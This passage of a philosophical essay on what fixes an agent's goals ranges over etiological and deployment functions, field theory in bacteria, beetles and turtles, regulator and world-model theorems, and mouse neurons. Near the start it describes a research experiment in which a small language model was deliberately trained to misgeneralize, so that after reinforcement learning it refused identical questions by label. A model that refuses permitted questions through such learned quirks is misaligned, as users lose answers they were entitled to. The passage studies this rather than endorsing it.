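A clearer change in what a model does comes from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, who built their models to misgeneralize. They labelled multiple-choice questions either A or B, and used the same questions with both labels. They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model behaved like a mixture of the two:

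π(y | x) = w π_Alice(y | x) + (1 − w) π_Bob(y | x)

Here x is a question, y is a response, and w is the probability of responding as Alice, which was about one half. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Bob refuses these questions and gets no reward, so the expected reward is w times Alice's, and the model can increase it by increasing w. Alice's behavior on B questions doesn't affect the reward. As the researchers expected, the model came to respond as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the identical B questions. When they trained it on B questions instead, the opposite happened.

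The reinforcement learning never rewarded a refusal, so if only this stage counts, the model's goal was to answer correctly, and it fails whenever a B appears. If the earlier stage counts too, refusing B questions is part of what the model learned to do. Its dispositions support the second description. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may not resemble natural failures, but ordinary language models also go through several stages of training, so anyone applying a historical theory to them will also have to choose which stages count.

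In a more natural case, training on text seems to have affected an agent's behaviour without any reward for that behaviour. In further tests of the language model that moved through grids, Arghal and colleagues found that it always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door. But keys also influenced its route when they had no use. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

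### Functions from present use

Some philosophers think we should stop defining the functions of AI systems by their training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that the relevant functions come from what people want the system to do now. A system has the "deployment function" of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict the next word.

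A part of a system gets its function from what it contributes to the whole, even if nobody knows what the part does. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. According to the abstract, their wanting this was enough to give the minerals the function of forming plates. Similarly, a group of units in a network could have the function of carrying certain information even if no engineer has identified them.

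This proposal has the advantage of allowing for mistakes, since a part can fail to do what the system's purpose requires of it. It also suits researchers who examine networks to repair or improve them, because they usually care about how a network performs its present task. If a network's weights had come together by chance, like Swampman, its parts could have functions as soon as somebody put it to use.

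Suppose two companies install identical copies of the CoinRun network. One uses its copy to collect coins, and the other uses its copy to check that new levels can be finished. Both copies play the same level, with the coin at the end, and all their activations match. Some units become active near the end wall. In the first copy, they help by indicating where the coin is, and in the second, by indicating where the level ends. So identical activations have different contents, as externalists about content would expect. If a level designer then moves the coin, both copies make the same jumps, but the first malfunctions while the second still works as it should.

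That is a sensible description for the companies to use, since only the first needs to retrain its network, but it is less plausible as an account of what each network is after. If the second company decided to start collecting coins, its network would, on that account, acquire a new goal without any change to its weights, its activations or the level it was playing. The definition also counts design as well as use. If the original engineers built the network to collect coins, the second company's copy has one function from its design and another from its use, and when it runs past a coin it fails at the first and succeeds at the second.

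The abstract argues that deployment functions suit researchers' interest in predicting failures. But we can infer from the first company's purpose only that running past the coin would be a failure. To predict that the network will run past it, we need to know the network's dispositions, which are the same in both copies.

The proposal was meant to explain what a network's internal states represent, and it can do that without explaining the network's goals. To extend it to goals, an externalist would have to show that an agent is after whatever people use it for. This is not generally true of people. Two companies might sponsor the same marathon runner, one to sell shoes and the other to sell watches, while she is only trying to beat her sister.

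## Surroundings that guide behaviour

An agent's history can explain its behaviour, but it cannot guide the agent from moment to moment. Duke University's *Teleology*, a page on the biologist Daniel McShea's work, makes this point about bacteria. Natural selection equipped them to find food, but it does not direct them as they swim. McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock argue that the bacteria's present surroundings do. If so, we need to know whether surroundings that guide an agent also help determine what it is after.

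### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and later Ernest Nagel, identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour. Persistence is returning to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity is finding that path from different starting points. A homing torpedo shows both. If a current drags it sideways, it turns back towards the target ship, and it can find the ship from many release points. A thrown ball lacks persistence because it does not return to its course after a gust of wind.

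Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, explain this behaviour by a structure outside the entity, which they call a field. The torpedo moves through sound coming from the ship, and wherever it strays, the sound is there to guide it back. A field is any physical thing that is larger than the entity it guides, surrounds that entity and can influence it. It need not be a field in the physicist's sense. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) treat the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field, because they can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds move to where there are fewer insects. Mechanisms inside the entity, such as the torpedo's microphones and rudder, detect the field and respond to it. On this theory the mechanisms are essential, but it is "always and only the field that directs".

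The main argument for field theory comes from engineering. Suppose a self-driving car had no satellite signals or map and followed a stored list of every turn of the steering wheel. After one skid, all the later turns would be wrong, whereas a field would still be there to guide the car. This is a good reason not to store movements, but an agent could instead store a destination and use its surroundings to reach it. Several of field theorists' favourite examples seem to work this way.

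### Outside the guided part

A field has to be outside the thing it guides, but it can be inside the organism. In an embryo, chemical gradients spread across many cells and direct how each one moves and develops. Babcock and McShea also describe experiments on flatworms by the biologist Michael Levin. If a researcher cuts off a flatworm's head and tail and alters the electrical state of what remains, the worm can grow a head at each end. It does so again after further cuts, although its genes haven't changed. The electrical pattern responsible is outside the worm's cells but inside the worm.

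McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, therefore recommend always saying what a field is external to. This matters for the duplicate test. If we draw the worm's boundary at its skin, its electrical pattern is part of its internal state s, and an exact duplicate would share it. Field theory can then be true of the worm without supporting externalism about its goals.

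The same applies to human wants. Babcock and McShea propose that an intention is a field that surrounds conscious thought and guides it, as an electric field guides a charged particle. In their example, a woman intends to buy bread. Her car keys, the traffic and a friend's twenty-minute phone call distract her, but the intention keeps bringing her back to the bread. They admit that neuroscientists know little about how wants drive thought, and they rely partly on the observation that intentions feel vague and change slowly. Even if they are right, the intention is inside her. They add that larger fields, such as the smell of a bakery or an advertisement, guide intentions from outside the person. Internalists can accept this too, because an advertisement gives someone a desire for bread by changing her brain.

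### How a bacterium finds food

Bacteria are a better case for the externalist, because the field is outside the whole organism and the organism has so little inside it. *E. coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. It swims fairly straight while the filaments turn together, which is called a run, but when some reverse, it tumbles on the spot and sets off in a new direction.

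In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a microscope that tracked them in three dimensions. In a uniform solution, the cells swam at about 14 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. A run lasted 0.86 seconds on average and a tumble 0.14 seconds, and the direction changed by an average of 68 degrees from one run to the next. So an average run covered 12 micrometres, about six times the length of the cell.

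A cell in a food gradient does not turn towards the food. It still tumbles into a more or less random direction, but it tumbles later if things are improving. Its receptors and the proteins they control respond to the difference between the concentration over the past second or so and the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration has risen, the cell is less likely to tumble, so runs up the gradient last longer. To see the effect, imagine a cell that can only move up or down the gradient. Let v be its speed, t₊ and t₋ the average lengths of runs up and down, and τ the length of a tumble. Its average speed up the gradient is:

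v(t₊ − t₋) / (t₊ + t₋ + 2τ)

Suppose a cell's runs down the gradient last the usual 0.86 seconds and its runs up the gradient last 1.2 seconds (an invented figure). The cell then moves up the gradient at about 2 micrometres per second, or 7 millimetres an hour, although almost half its runs take it down.

The cell can do this without representing where the food is. All it retains is a brief trace of whether the concentration has been rising, and the trace would be the same if the food were in the opposite direction. This is the best example so far of the kind of goal-directed behaviour that Rajcic and Søgaard propose. (Some theorems about control say that agents with harder tasks must contain a model of what they control.)

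A sugar gradient can guide a cell without determining its goal. Suppose two identical cells are in gradients that rise in opposite directions, so that one drifts left and the other right. If each cell were after a particular drop of sugar, their goals would differ. But each would climb the other's gradient just as readily if they changed places. They seem to have the same goal, which is sugar but no particular drop of it, just as Quine's speaker wants a sloop but no particular one.

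We also can't tell from the gradient what that goal is. *E. coli* will climb a gradient of alpha-methylaspartate, a chemical that resembles a nutrient but cannot feed it. This gradient guides the cell just as a nutrient's would. We have to look beyond the gradient to decide whether the cell has made a mistake, as with the magnetic bacteria in the wrong hemisphere.

### Dung beetles and the Milky Way

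Some fields do not lead to the goal. A dung beetle that has made a ball of dung has to get it away from the pile before another beetle steals it, and the quickest way is in a straight line. Dacke, Baird and colleagues (2013), in *Dung Beetles Use the Milky Way for Orientation*, tested how beetles keep to that line at night. They released each beetle with its ball at the centre of a circle of level sand, inside a featureless wall one metre high, and filmed it from above until it was 120 centimetres from the centre. Some beetles wore small cardboard caps that blocked their view of the sky but not of the ground. Ten capped beetles travelled an average of 477 centimetres to get that far, nearly four times the straight-line distance.

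Dung beetles without caps rolled straight under a starry sky but not under cloud. To find out which stars mattered, Dacke and colleagues moved the arena into a planetarium and found that the beetles kept their bearings as well with only the Milky Way visible as with the whole sky. According to Live Science's *Wow! Dung Beetles Navigate by the Stars*, they crossed the arena more slowly under every other sky, including one with only the brightest stars. The bee researcher Lars Chittka suggested in National Geographic that the Milky Way may have no special importance for the beetles, and that they might use anything that stays in place for long enough, such as a tree or a mountain.

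A dung beetle leaving a dung pile uses the sky as a fixed reference, but it must also retain the direction in which it set out. The stars would look the same if the pile were on the other side of the beetle, and two beetles can leave one pile in opposite directions under the same sky, each keeping to its own line. So Babcock and McShea can't be quite right when they conclude, in *Agency as Internal Control*, that only the light in the sky, and nothing inside the beetle, carries information about where the pile is and which way leads away from it. They themselves cite research on neurons in the beetle's brain whose activity corresponds to "celestial snapshots".

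Caps that block a dung beetle's view of the sky also count against the idea that the sky provides its goal. A capped beetle keeps rolling its ball but goes round in loops. If the sky provided the goal, the cap would take the goal away. It is more natural to say that the beetle is still trying to get away from the dung pile but has lost the means of doing so.

### Turtles in a false magnetic field

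Sea turtles have a definite destination, so they allow a closer test of what the field contributes. Babcock and McShea often mention turtles that use the earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. Young turtles also return to their feeding grounds. In a 2004 study, Kenneth Lohmann and colleagues caught green turtles at feeding grounds off the east coast of Florida, tethered each one in a pool near the coast, and used electric coils to imitate the magnetic field of a place about 340 kilometres to the north or south. Turtles in the northern field swam roughly south and those in the southern field swam roughly north, which would have taken them back to their feeding grounds if they had really been in the places whose fields were imitated.

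We can describe a simplified turtle with two quantities. Let b(x) be the strength of the magnetic field at a place x on the coast, which increases towards the north, and let h be the strength that the turtle has learned at home. The turtle follows this rule:

if b(x) > h, swim south

if b(x) < h, swim north

The turtle stops at the place x* where b(x*) = h. A turtle whose home is further north has a larger h, so it may swim north through water where the first turtle swims south. The field is the same for both, so their destinations differ because of the value of h inside each turtle.

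But the place h picks out depends on the magnetic field along the coast. If that field were different, the same turtle would stop somewhere else. The two astronauts' internal states likewise gave them a destination only in combination with their surroundings.

The earth's magnetic field changes slowly, so a turtle that has been away for many years may find the right magnetic reading at the wrong beach. In 2015 J. Roger Brothers and Lohmann reported that loggerhead turtles' nests in Florida became more crowded where changes in the field had brought the magnetic values of neighbouring beaches closer together. Suppose one of these turtles nests a few kilometres from where it hatched. It has missed if it was after its old beach, but not if it was after any place with the right reading. Field theory gives no reason to prefer either answer. We would learn more by seeing whether the turtle kept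 searching if the place with the right reading had no sand.

Lohmann's experiment is also close to a duplicate test. The two groups of turtles came from the same area and differed only in the magnetic field around them. Both groups were trying to get home, but they swam in opposite directions because the coils misled them about where they were. It would be odd to say that one group wanted to go south and the other north. So changing the surroundings can reverse an agent's direction without changing its goal.

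### A ball in a bowl

A ball rolling in a bowl returns to the bottom if we push it (persistence) and reaches the bottom from any point on the side (plasticity). Gravity also surrounds it everywhere, so field theory counts it as goal-directed. McShea and Babcock accept this result, which most people would take as a refutation, and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The ball has very little because it has no inner structure that matters. A beetle has much more because it contains many levels of larger structures guiding smaller ones, and many such systems working side by side.

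This reply is about how complicated the guided thing is, which is different from how goal-directed it is. Babcock and McShea describe a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current while she tries to swim back to shore. They count her movement out to sea as goal-directed because the current guides her. But her nervous system is far more complicated than a beetle's, so complexity cannot explain why being out at sea is not her goal.

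Babcock and McShea also distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness. They compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a current with another who swims away from the shore to escape some noisy children. Both are directed out to sea, but the immediate source of the second swimmer's direction is a want in her own brain. She is therefore self-directed, and Babcock and McShea reserve the word "agency" for self-directedness. A rock falling down a well has almost no agency, while a bacterium has some because it controls its own filaments.

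The distinction classifies the two swimmers correctly, but it weakens the case for externalism. If a goal is what an agent's own behaviour aims at, only the second swimmer has the goal of getting away from the shore, and she has it because of what is inside her. Babcock and McShea say that their account of agency is internalist in the ordinary sense, since agency arises from processes inside the agent. It is externalist only in the sense that larger structures inside the agent guide smaller ones.

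Babcock and McShea also reach the surprising conclusion that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than in one. Without a gradient to constrain the bacterium, its own parts completely control where it goes, even though it wanders aimlessly and eventually starves. By the same reasoning, a beetle gains agency when its eyes are covered. Babcock and McShea welcome this result and argue that organisms do best when they give up some control to their surroundings. But a walker who reads a signpost does not seem to have given up control of where she is going. The signpost helps her go where she wants, and it would have helped her just as much if she had wanted to take the other road.

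### Seeking what is not there

Agents also seek things that do not exist. In 1943 the cyberneticists Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed at reaching a certain relation to another object or event. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the object may be missing. A cat can crouch at a mousehole when there is no mouse. Its behaviour is just as purposeful as when there is one, so its purpose cannot consist in a relation to the mouse.

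Field theory can explain how an agent pursues something that isn't there, because the field that guides the agent need not come from the thing it is after. A decoy that makes the noise of a ship will attract a torpedo. Lohmann's turtles swam purposefully, as if towards feeding grounds, although the feeding grounds did not lie in that direction. In both cases a real field guides the agent but does not lead it to the kind of thing it is after.

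But this answer separates the guide from the goal, so we can no longer identify the goal from the field. A ship and a decoy may make the same sound. If the torpedo has failed when it hits the decoy, that is because of what its makers built it for or something in the torpedo itself. Someone searching for unicorns presents a harder problem, since no scent or sound leads her from one empty forest to the next. Babcock and McShea would say that her intention is the field, and that it keeps directing her thoughts back to the search. This answer to Scheffler is plausible, but it puts the source of direction inside her.

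### Guidance that living things make for themselves

In *Living systems are targeted*, García-Valdecasas (2025) makes the related complaint that field theory misses what is special about organisms. Terminal processes run down towards equilibrium, as when a ball in a bowl loses its energy to friction and comes to rest. Targeted processes stay away from equilibrium by making use of the tendency towards it. A bacterium breaks down sugar to repair itself and keep its filaments turning, and it dies if it stops. García-Valdecasas argues that living systems generate their own sources of guidance and are directed at themselves as well as at outside fields.

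McShea and Babcock had already replied to similar views in 2024. They pointed out that a field can arise from the parts it guides, as the gradients in an embryo do, so field theory allows organisms to produce their own guidance. They also argued that self-maintenance is not unique to life, since a hurricane maintains itself by drawing in warm, moist air, and that living things do more than maintain themselves, since an embryo develops into something new.

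These replies show that field theory can describe self-made guidance, but they do not explain why some destinations are better for the organism than others. The bacterium that climbs towards alpha-methylaspartate is guided perfectly well, but the chemical won't keep it alive. García-Valdecasas's distinction gives us a reason to call this a failure. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) develop a similar idea, basing the difference between success and error on an organism's self-maintenance rather than its evolutionary past.

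On an account like theirs, Swampman could have goals as soon as he formed, because he would already need water to stay alive. But the account supports externalism less than the appeal to history did. Whether a chemical can feed a bacterium depends mainly on the bacterium's own chemistry, so exact duplicates would need the same food. Their surroundings could still affect other needs, such as where they must go to be safe.

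### Satellite signals and machines that want

*Field goals*, a 2022 conference abstract on field theory, applies the theory to a self-driving car. Satellite signals form a field around the car and guide it to its destination wherever it starts and whatever obstacles it meets. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver in the car uses the signals' delays to work out how far away the satellites are, and so where the car is. Every car on the road receives the same signals, but two cars side by side will take different exits if they have different addresses in memory, so the stored address determines where each car is going.

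If someone broadcasts false signals that make every receiver place itself one kilometre west of its true position, the car will stop a kilometre east of the address. Its passenger will say that it has missed its destination. This complaint is harder to dismiss than the householder's complaint about the radiator valve beside the hot pipe, because the car contains an address and has stopped somewhere else. The address is a string of letters and numbers that stands for a particular house because of how people have named the streets. So the car's destination may still depend on its surroundings, but through what the address refers to rather than through the satellite signals.

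Some vehicles can also find their way without such a field. A submerged submarine can navigate for days by measuring its own turns and accelerations and computing how far it has moved. If a current pushes it off course, it can correct itself without any outside signal marking the route. Small measurement errors add up, so it eventually needs to check its position against something outside, as we would expect from Babcock and McShea's argument about fragility. *Field goals* allows that we can imagine goal-directed systems without fields but maintains that real ones always seem to use them, though the submarine looks like an exception between checks.

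McShea applied the theory to computers in *Machine wanting* (2013). His argument begins with a point from the philosopher David Hume and can be set out as follows:

1. Wants are physical things or events, and are not propositions.
2. Logic only takes us from some propositions to others.
3. So no chain of logic can end in a want.
4. So a machine that ran on pure logic would never want anything.

The Duke page gives the example of a purely logical being that sees a bear charging at it. The being correctly concludes that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it doesn't care.

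The argument seems right about a being that only draws conclusions. It is less clear that it applies to any actual computer, because a computer running a program is also a physical system whose states can cause it to act. The CoinRun network moves its character to the right without first having to conclude that it should. Whether such a machine wants anything would then depend on how its parts are organised, which is the subject of McShea's positive proposal. He suggests that the mechanism that generates human behaviour probably lies within a larger neural field. The mechanism can wander somewhat, and the field draws it back. A programmer might be able to reproduce this arrangement in software, with one process "inside" another only virtually. But McShea thinks goal direction may work better when the containment is physical, so machines that want things might need a new kind of hardware.

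On this proposal, the want is inside the machine but outside the part that produces behaviour. An exact copy of the machine would contain the same field and be under the same pressure to act. Its surroundings could still affect which object the want was about, as they did for the astronaut and her duplicate, but they would not have to supply the want itself. An engineer following McShea's design would have to build the want into the machine.

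## What successful control requires inside the agent

An engineer could perhaps make a machine want something without building in any description of that thing. An agent that reliably reaches an outcome might contain a model of its environment, meaning information about how its surroundings behave and respond to its actions. It might contain a representation of its goal, meaning a state that stands for the outcome and that the agent uses to steer towards it. A car's navigation system has a map as its model and an address as its goal representation, and the driver can erase the address without affecting the map. An agent might instead have neither and contain only a mechanism that produces the outcome, in the way that a roof gutter delivers rainwater to the drain.

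Several theorems are meant to show that a successful agent must have a model. They do not show that it must also represent its goal, though they are easy to misread that way.

### Watt's governor

James Watt used a device from windmills to keep the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing up and outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

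In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed this governor as a model for explaining the mind without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that would repeatedly measure the engine's speed, compare it with a desired speed and calculate how far to move the valve. Watt's governor goes through no such steps. Engine speed, arm angle and valve opening affect one another continuously, and the speed at which they settle follows from how the parts are made. If we ignore friction and the weight of the linkage, the arms settle at an angle θ from the spindle such that:

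cos θ = g / (lω²)

Here g is the strength of gravity, l is the length of the arms and ω is the speed of the spindle. Suppose the arms are half a metre long, and the engine needs the amount of steam that the valve lets through when they hang at 45 degrees. The spindle then settles at about 50 revolutions a minute. (With a heavier linkage, the weight of the balls would matter too.)

Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replied that the governor does contain a representation, because the angle of its arms stands in for the speed of the flywheel. On his analysis, a representation carries information about one thing for use by another. The arm angle carries information about the flywheel's speed, and the valve uses it. Van Gelder had pointed out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel answered that they don't need the word, since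 their explanations already rely on the arms standing in for the speed. He added that the flywheel, arms and valve work on different principles: steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force raises the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. The valve can respond to the flywheel's speed only because the arms convert it into an angle.

This is a good reply, but it concerns the engine's current speed. The computational governor would also store its desired speed, perhaps as the number 50, and nothing in Watt's governor obviously corresponds to that number. The arm angle changes with the engine's speed, whereas the target is supposed to stay fixed. The arm length and linkage shape do stay fixed, and they help determine the speed at which the engine settles. But so does gravity, and it would be odd to say that gravity represents the target speed.

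Suppose an engineer adds a screw that adjusts the governor's linkage, with a different speed for each setting. This strengthens the case for a goal representation, because the screw is there to set the speed and we can change its setting without changing the rest of the mechanism. The sea turtle's learned value for the magnetic field at home has a similar role. Without the screw, the governor seems to represent its current speed and to have a mechanism that produces a steady speed, but it doesn't seem to represent that steady speed.

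We can also run the duplicate test on the governor by taking an exact copy to the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. If the engine needs the valve at the same opening, the arms still settle at 45 degrees, but the spindle now turns at about 20 revolutions a minute. As with the radiator valve, the goal has changed if we define it as the speed the governor holds, but not if we define it as the speed its maker intended.

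### What Conant and Ashby proved

The idea that control requires a model owes much to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, whose title claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds to the state y with an action a, possibly choosing at random, and the state and action together determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

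H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. If z₁ is at least as common overall, the regulator could lower the entropy by always choosing z₁ in that state. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. It could still choose randomly between two actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. In those that remain, the state determines the action:

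a = h(y)

Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. But h may assign the same action to every state. If closing a floodgate keeps a field dry whatever the river does, a regulator that always keeps it closed is optimal, and its "model" of the river is just the instruction to keep the gate closed. For this reason, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

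The theorem is even less informative about goals, because low entropy only requires the outcome to be predictable. A heating system that always kept a greenhouse at 60 °C and killed every plant would be a perfect regulator by this standard.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result using a different notion of a model. In this sense, an agent has a model if an observer could interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that change sensibly as it acts and receives information.

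Let s be the agent's internal state and y the state of its environment. The observer first chooses a "good set", the pairs (s, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set L of pairs such that every pair in L is good, and an agent and environment that start in L never leave it. The observer can then say that an agent in state s believes the environment to be in one of the states that go with s in L:

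B(s) = {y : (s, y) is in L}

Similarly, let W(s) be the environmental states that go with s in the good set. These are the states the observer interprets the agent as wanting. The theorem is that the agent is a good regulator, with L as the set it stays in, if and only if:

1. the beliefs B(s) update consistently with what the agent does and senses
2. B(s) is contained in W(s) for every s, so the agent always believes that it is succeeding
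3. B(s) is non-empty for at least one s.

A heater controller with two internal states, on and off, shows how this works. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The controller reads a thermometer after each minute, switches off at 21 °C or above, switches on at 19 °C or below, and otherwise stays as it was. Suppose that the observer counts 19 to 21 °C as success. If the heater starts on at 19 °C, the system repeats four steps:

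| Controller now | Room now | Room a minute later | Controller a minute later |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 °C | 20 °C | On |
| On | 20 °C | 21 °C | Off |
| Off | 21 °C | 20 °C | Off |
| Off | 20 °C | 19 °C | On |

The pairs in the first two columns make up L, so B(on) = {19, 20} and B(off) = {20, 21}. When the controller is on, we interpret it as believing the room is at 19 or 20 °C. After a minute of heating, it should expect 20 or 21 °C. If the thermometer then shows 21 °C, the controller switches off, and we interpret it as believing the room is at 20 or 21 °C. It could have concluded the temperature was exactly 21 °C, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information as long as it doesn't rule out anything its evidence leaves open.

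The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. The theorem still applies if the door stays open, but Virgo and colleagues agree that we needn't take this interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose internal state changes as she rules out suspects. Trivial beliefs explain how some simple robots can do their tasks with no apparent model. The theorem applies to them too, but the models it lets us attribute to them may be almost as trivial as the doorstop's.

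The observer's choice of a good set is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to discover the agent's goal. The heater controller also succeeds if the good set is every temperature above 15 °C, to protect a houseplant, or every temperature below 25 °C, to protect wine. Its behaviour and its attributed beliefs are the same in all three cases. Virgo and colleagues accept that the goal comes from the observer. For a robot, the good set might be its designer's specification, and for an organism, it might represent a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution. So the observer has to decide what the agent is after before applying the theorem.

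The observer also chooses what the beliefs are about. Suppose we put the thermometer beside a hot pipe, as we did with the radiator valve, so that it reads three degrees too high. The controller goes through the same steps, but the room now moves between 16 and 18 °C. When the controller is on, we can interpret it as correctly believing that the room is at 16 or 17 °C, or we can keep our model of an ordinary room and interpret it as wrongly believing that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. Both sets of beliefs update consistently, and nothing inside the controller favours either.

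Virgo and colleagues say the choice is not arbitrary, because an interpretation works only if the system's behaviour has the right pattern. They also suggest ways to reduce the observer's role, such as scoring different interpretations or taking the good set to be all the states in which the system still exists. The second proposal might suit a bacterium, but it would give the heater controller the goal of not breaking. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets Watt's governor in a related way, using active inference, a theory on which agents act to make their predictions come true.

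### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent that has to do more needs a more substantial model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" can mean various things, including learned simulators and systems that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it for an approximation of the probabilities P(y′ | y, a) that action a in state y will lead to state y′. They prove that we can work out these probabilities from how an agent responds to a wide enough range of goals, without looking inside it.

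The proof works by offering the agent choices. Imagine a robot that has to push a sticky door ten times, returning to the same position after each attempt. The door opens on 70% of pushes, but we don't know that. We give the robot a goal it can achieve either by having the door open at most r times or by having it open more than r times. The robot's actions reveal which way it has chosen. If r is 2, a competent robot tries for more than 2, and if r is 9, it tries for at most 9. As we raise r from zero, a perfect robot switches at 7, because the door is more likely than not to open at most 7 times but not at most 6 times. From this switch we can infer that the door opens on between about 64% and 74% of pushes. More pushes would give a more accurate estimate.

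The theorem has several conditions. The environment must have finitely many states, every state must be reachable from every other, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to observe the whole state. It must also be competent at goals made up of as many as n steps, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For n greater than 1, the error in the recovered model P̂ then satisfies:

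|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one that is half as likely to succeed as a perfect agent. So even a fairly unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The bound is less useful for rare events, which an imperfect agent may not need to know about.

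Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

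An agent that only has to achieve a goal with its next action may not need a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. Their theorem also doesn't apply to a bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient by one fixed rule. Even for agents that meet its conditions, the theorem shows only that a model can be reconstructed from the agent's policy. The agent might never use that information to plan.

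A model of the world is also not a goal. P(y′ | y, a) gives the chance that turning left will take a mouse to the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants to get there. A mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that cheese once made sick could have the same model of the maze, and each would need it, one to find the cheese and the other to avoid it. In the theorem, the goal ψ is a separate input to the agent's policy, π(a | h; ψ), where h is what has happened so far. The researchers supply this goal, so the theorem doesn't show what the agent would do without one.

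Recovering the model also requires knowing ψ. If the robot at the sticky door tries for "at most 3" when "more than 3" is much more likely, it may be wrong about the door or may be trying to avoid opening it, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

Agents that can pursue many goals, however, need to keep track of the one they are currently pursuing. Watt's governor doesn't need to represent its target speed because it always holds the same speed under the same conditions. If an agent heads for different places at different times in the same surroundings, something must explain why its destination changes. It could be a state inside the agent, or something outside that the agent checks, such as a note.

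### Neurons that track progress

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that mice can do without such a representation. They cite an experiment by El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, 2024), who trained 13 mice to collect water in a maze of nine platforms in a three-by-three grid. Four platforms, a, b, c and d, provided water in that order, and then the sequence restarted at a. The water appeared only when a mouse poked its nose into the right well. Once a mouse had learned one sequence, the researchers gave it another with different platforms, up to 40 sequences in all.

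Experienced mice learned that the sequence was a loop. The first time they reached d in a new task, they took the shortest route back to a more often than chance, although they had never made that journey in that task. They were also more likely to go straight to a from d than from b or c.

El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice and found that 74% of the neurons responded to how far the mouse had got towards its next reward. For example, a neuron might fire halfway between any two rewards, wherever the next reward was and whether the journey took 9 seconds or 15. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the mice represent their progress and "do not need to represent a goal explicitly in order to reach it".

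This is a fair description of those neurons considered separately, since a neuron that fires halfway to every reward can't specify which platform the mouse should go to. But a mouse that has just reached d for the first time has to go to a particular platform. Suppose two mice are on the same platform in identical mazes, and one found its first reward in the left corner while the other found its first in the right. Each tends to return to its own corner, although nothing visible marks either one. Unless the mice have left a scent trail, the difference between them must be in their memories. The mouse therefore seems to have some internal state that specifies where it is going, whatever its progress neurons do.

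Further results in the same study suggest what this state might be. Some neurons also responded to how far around the loop the mouse was from a particular place. One neuron fired about three quarters of a loop after a reward at platform 6, about a quarter of a loop before the mouse was due back there. Other neurons responded in the same way to other places, including some along the route that gave no water. According to El-Gaby and colleagues, the activity of all these neurons at any moment encodes the whole route ahead. A neuron's activity at the right point in the loop also helped to predict whether the mouse would return to the neuron's preferred place, sometimes tens of seconds later. This held even after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials.

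These effects are modest. When the researchers used recordings from some tasks to predict where in the loop a neuron would fire in another, they were right for 39% of neurons, compared with 25% by chance. The recordings also don't show that the neurons cause the mouse's choices. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest testing this by stimulating selected neurons with light, to see whether the mouse later goes to the corresponding place.

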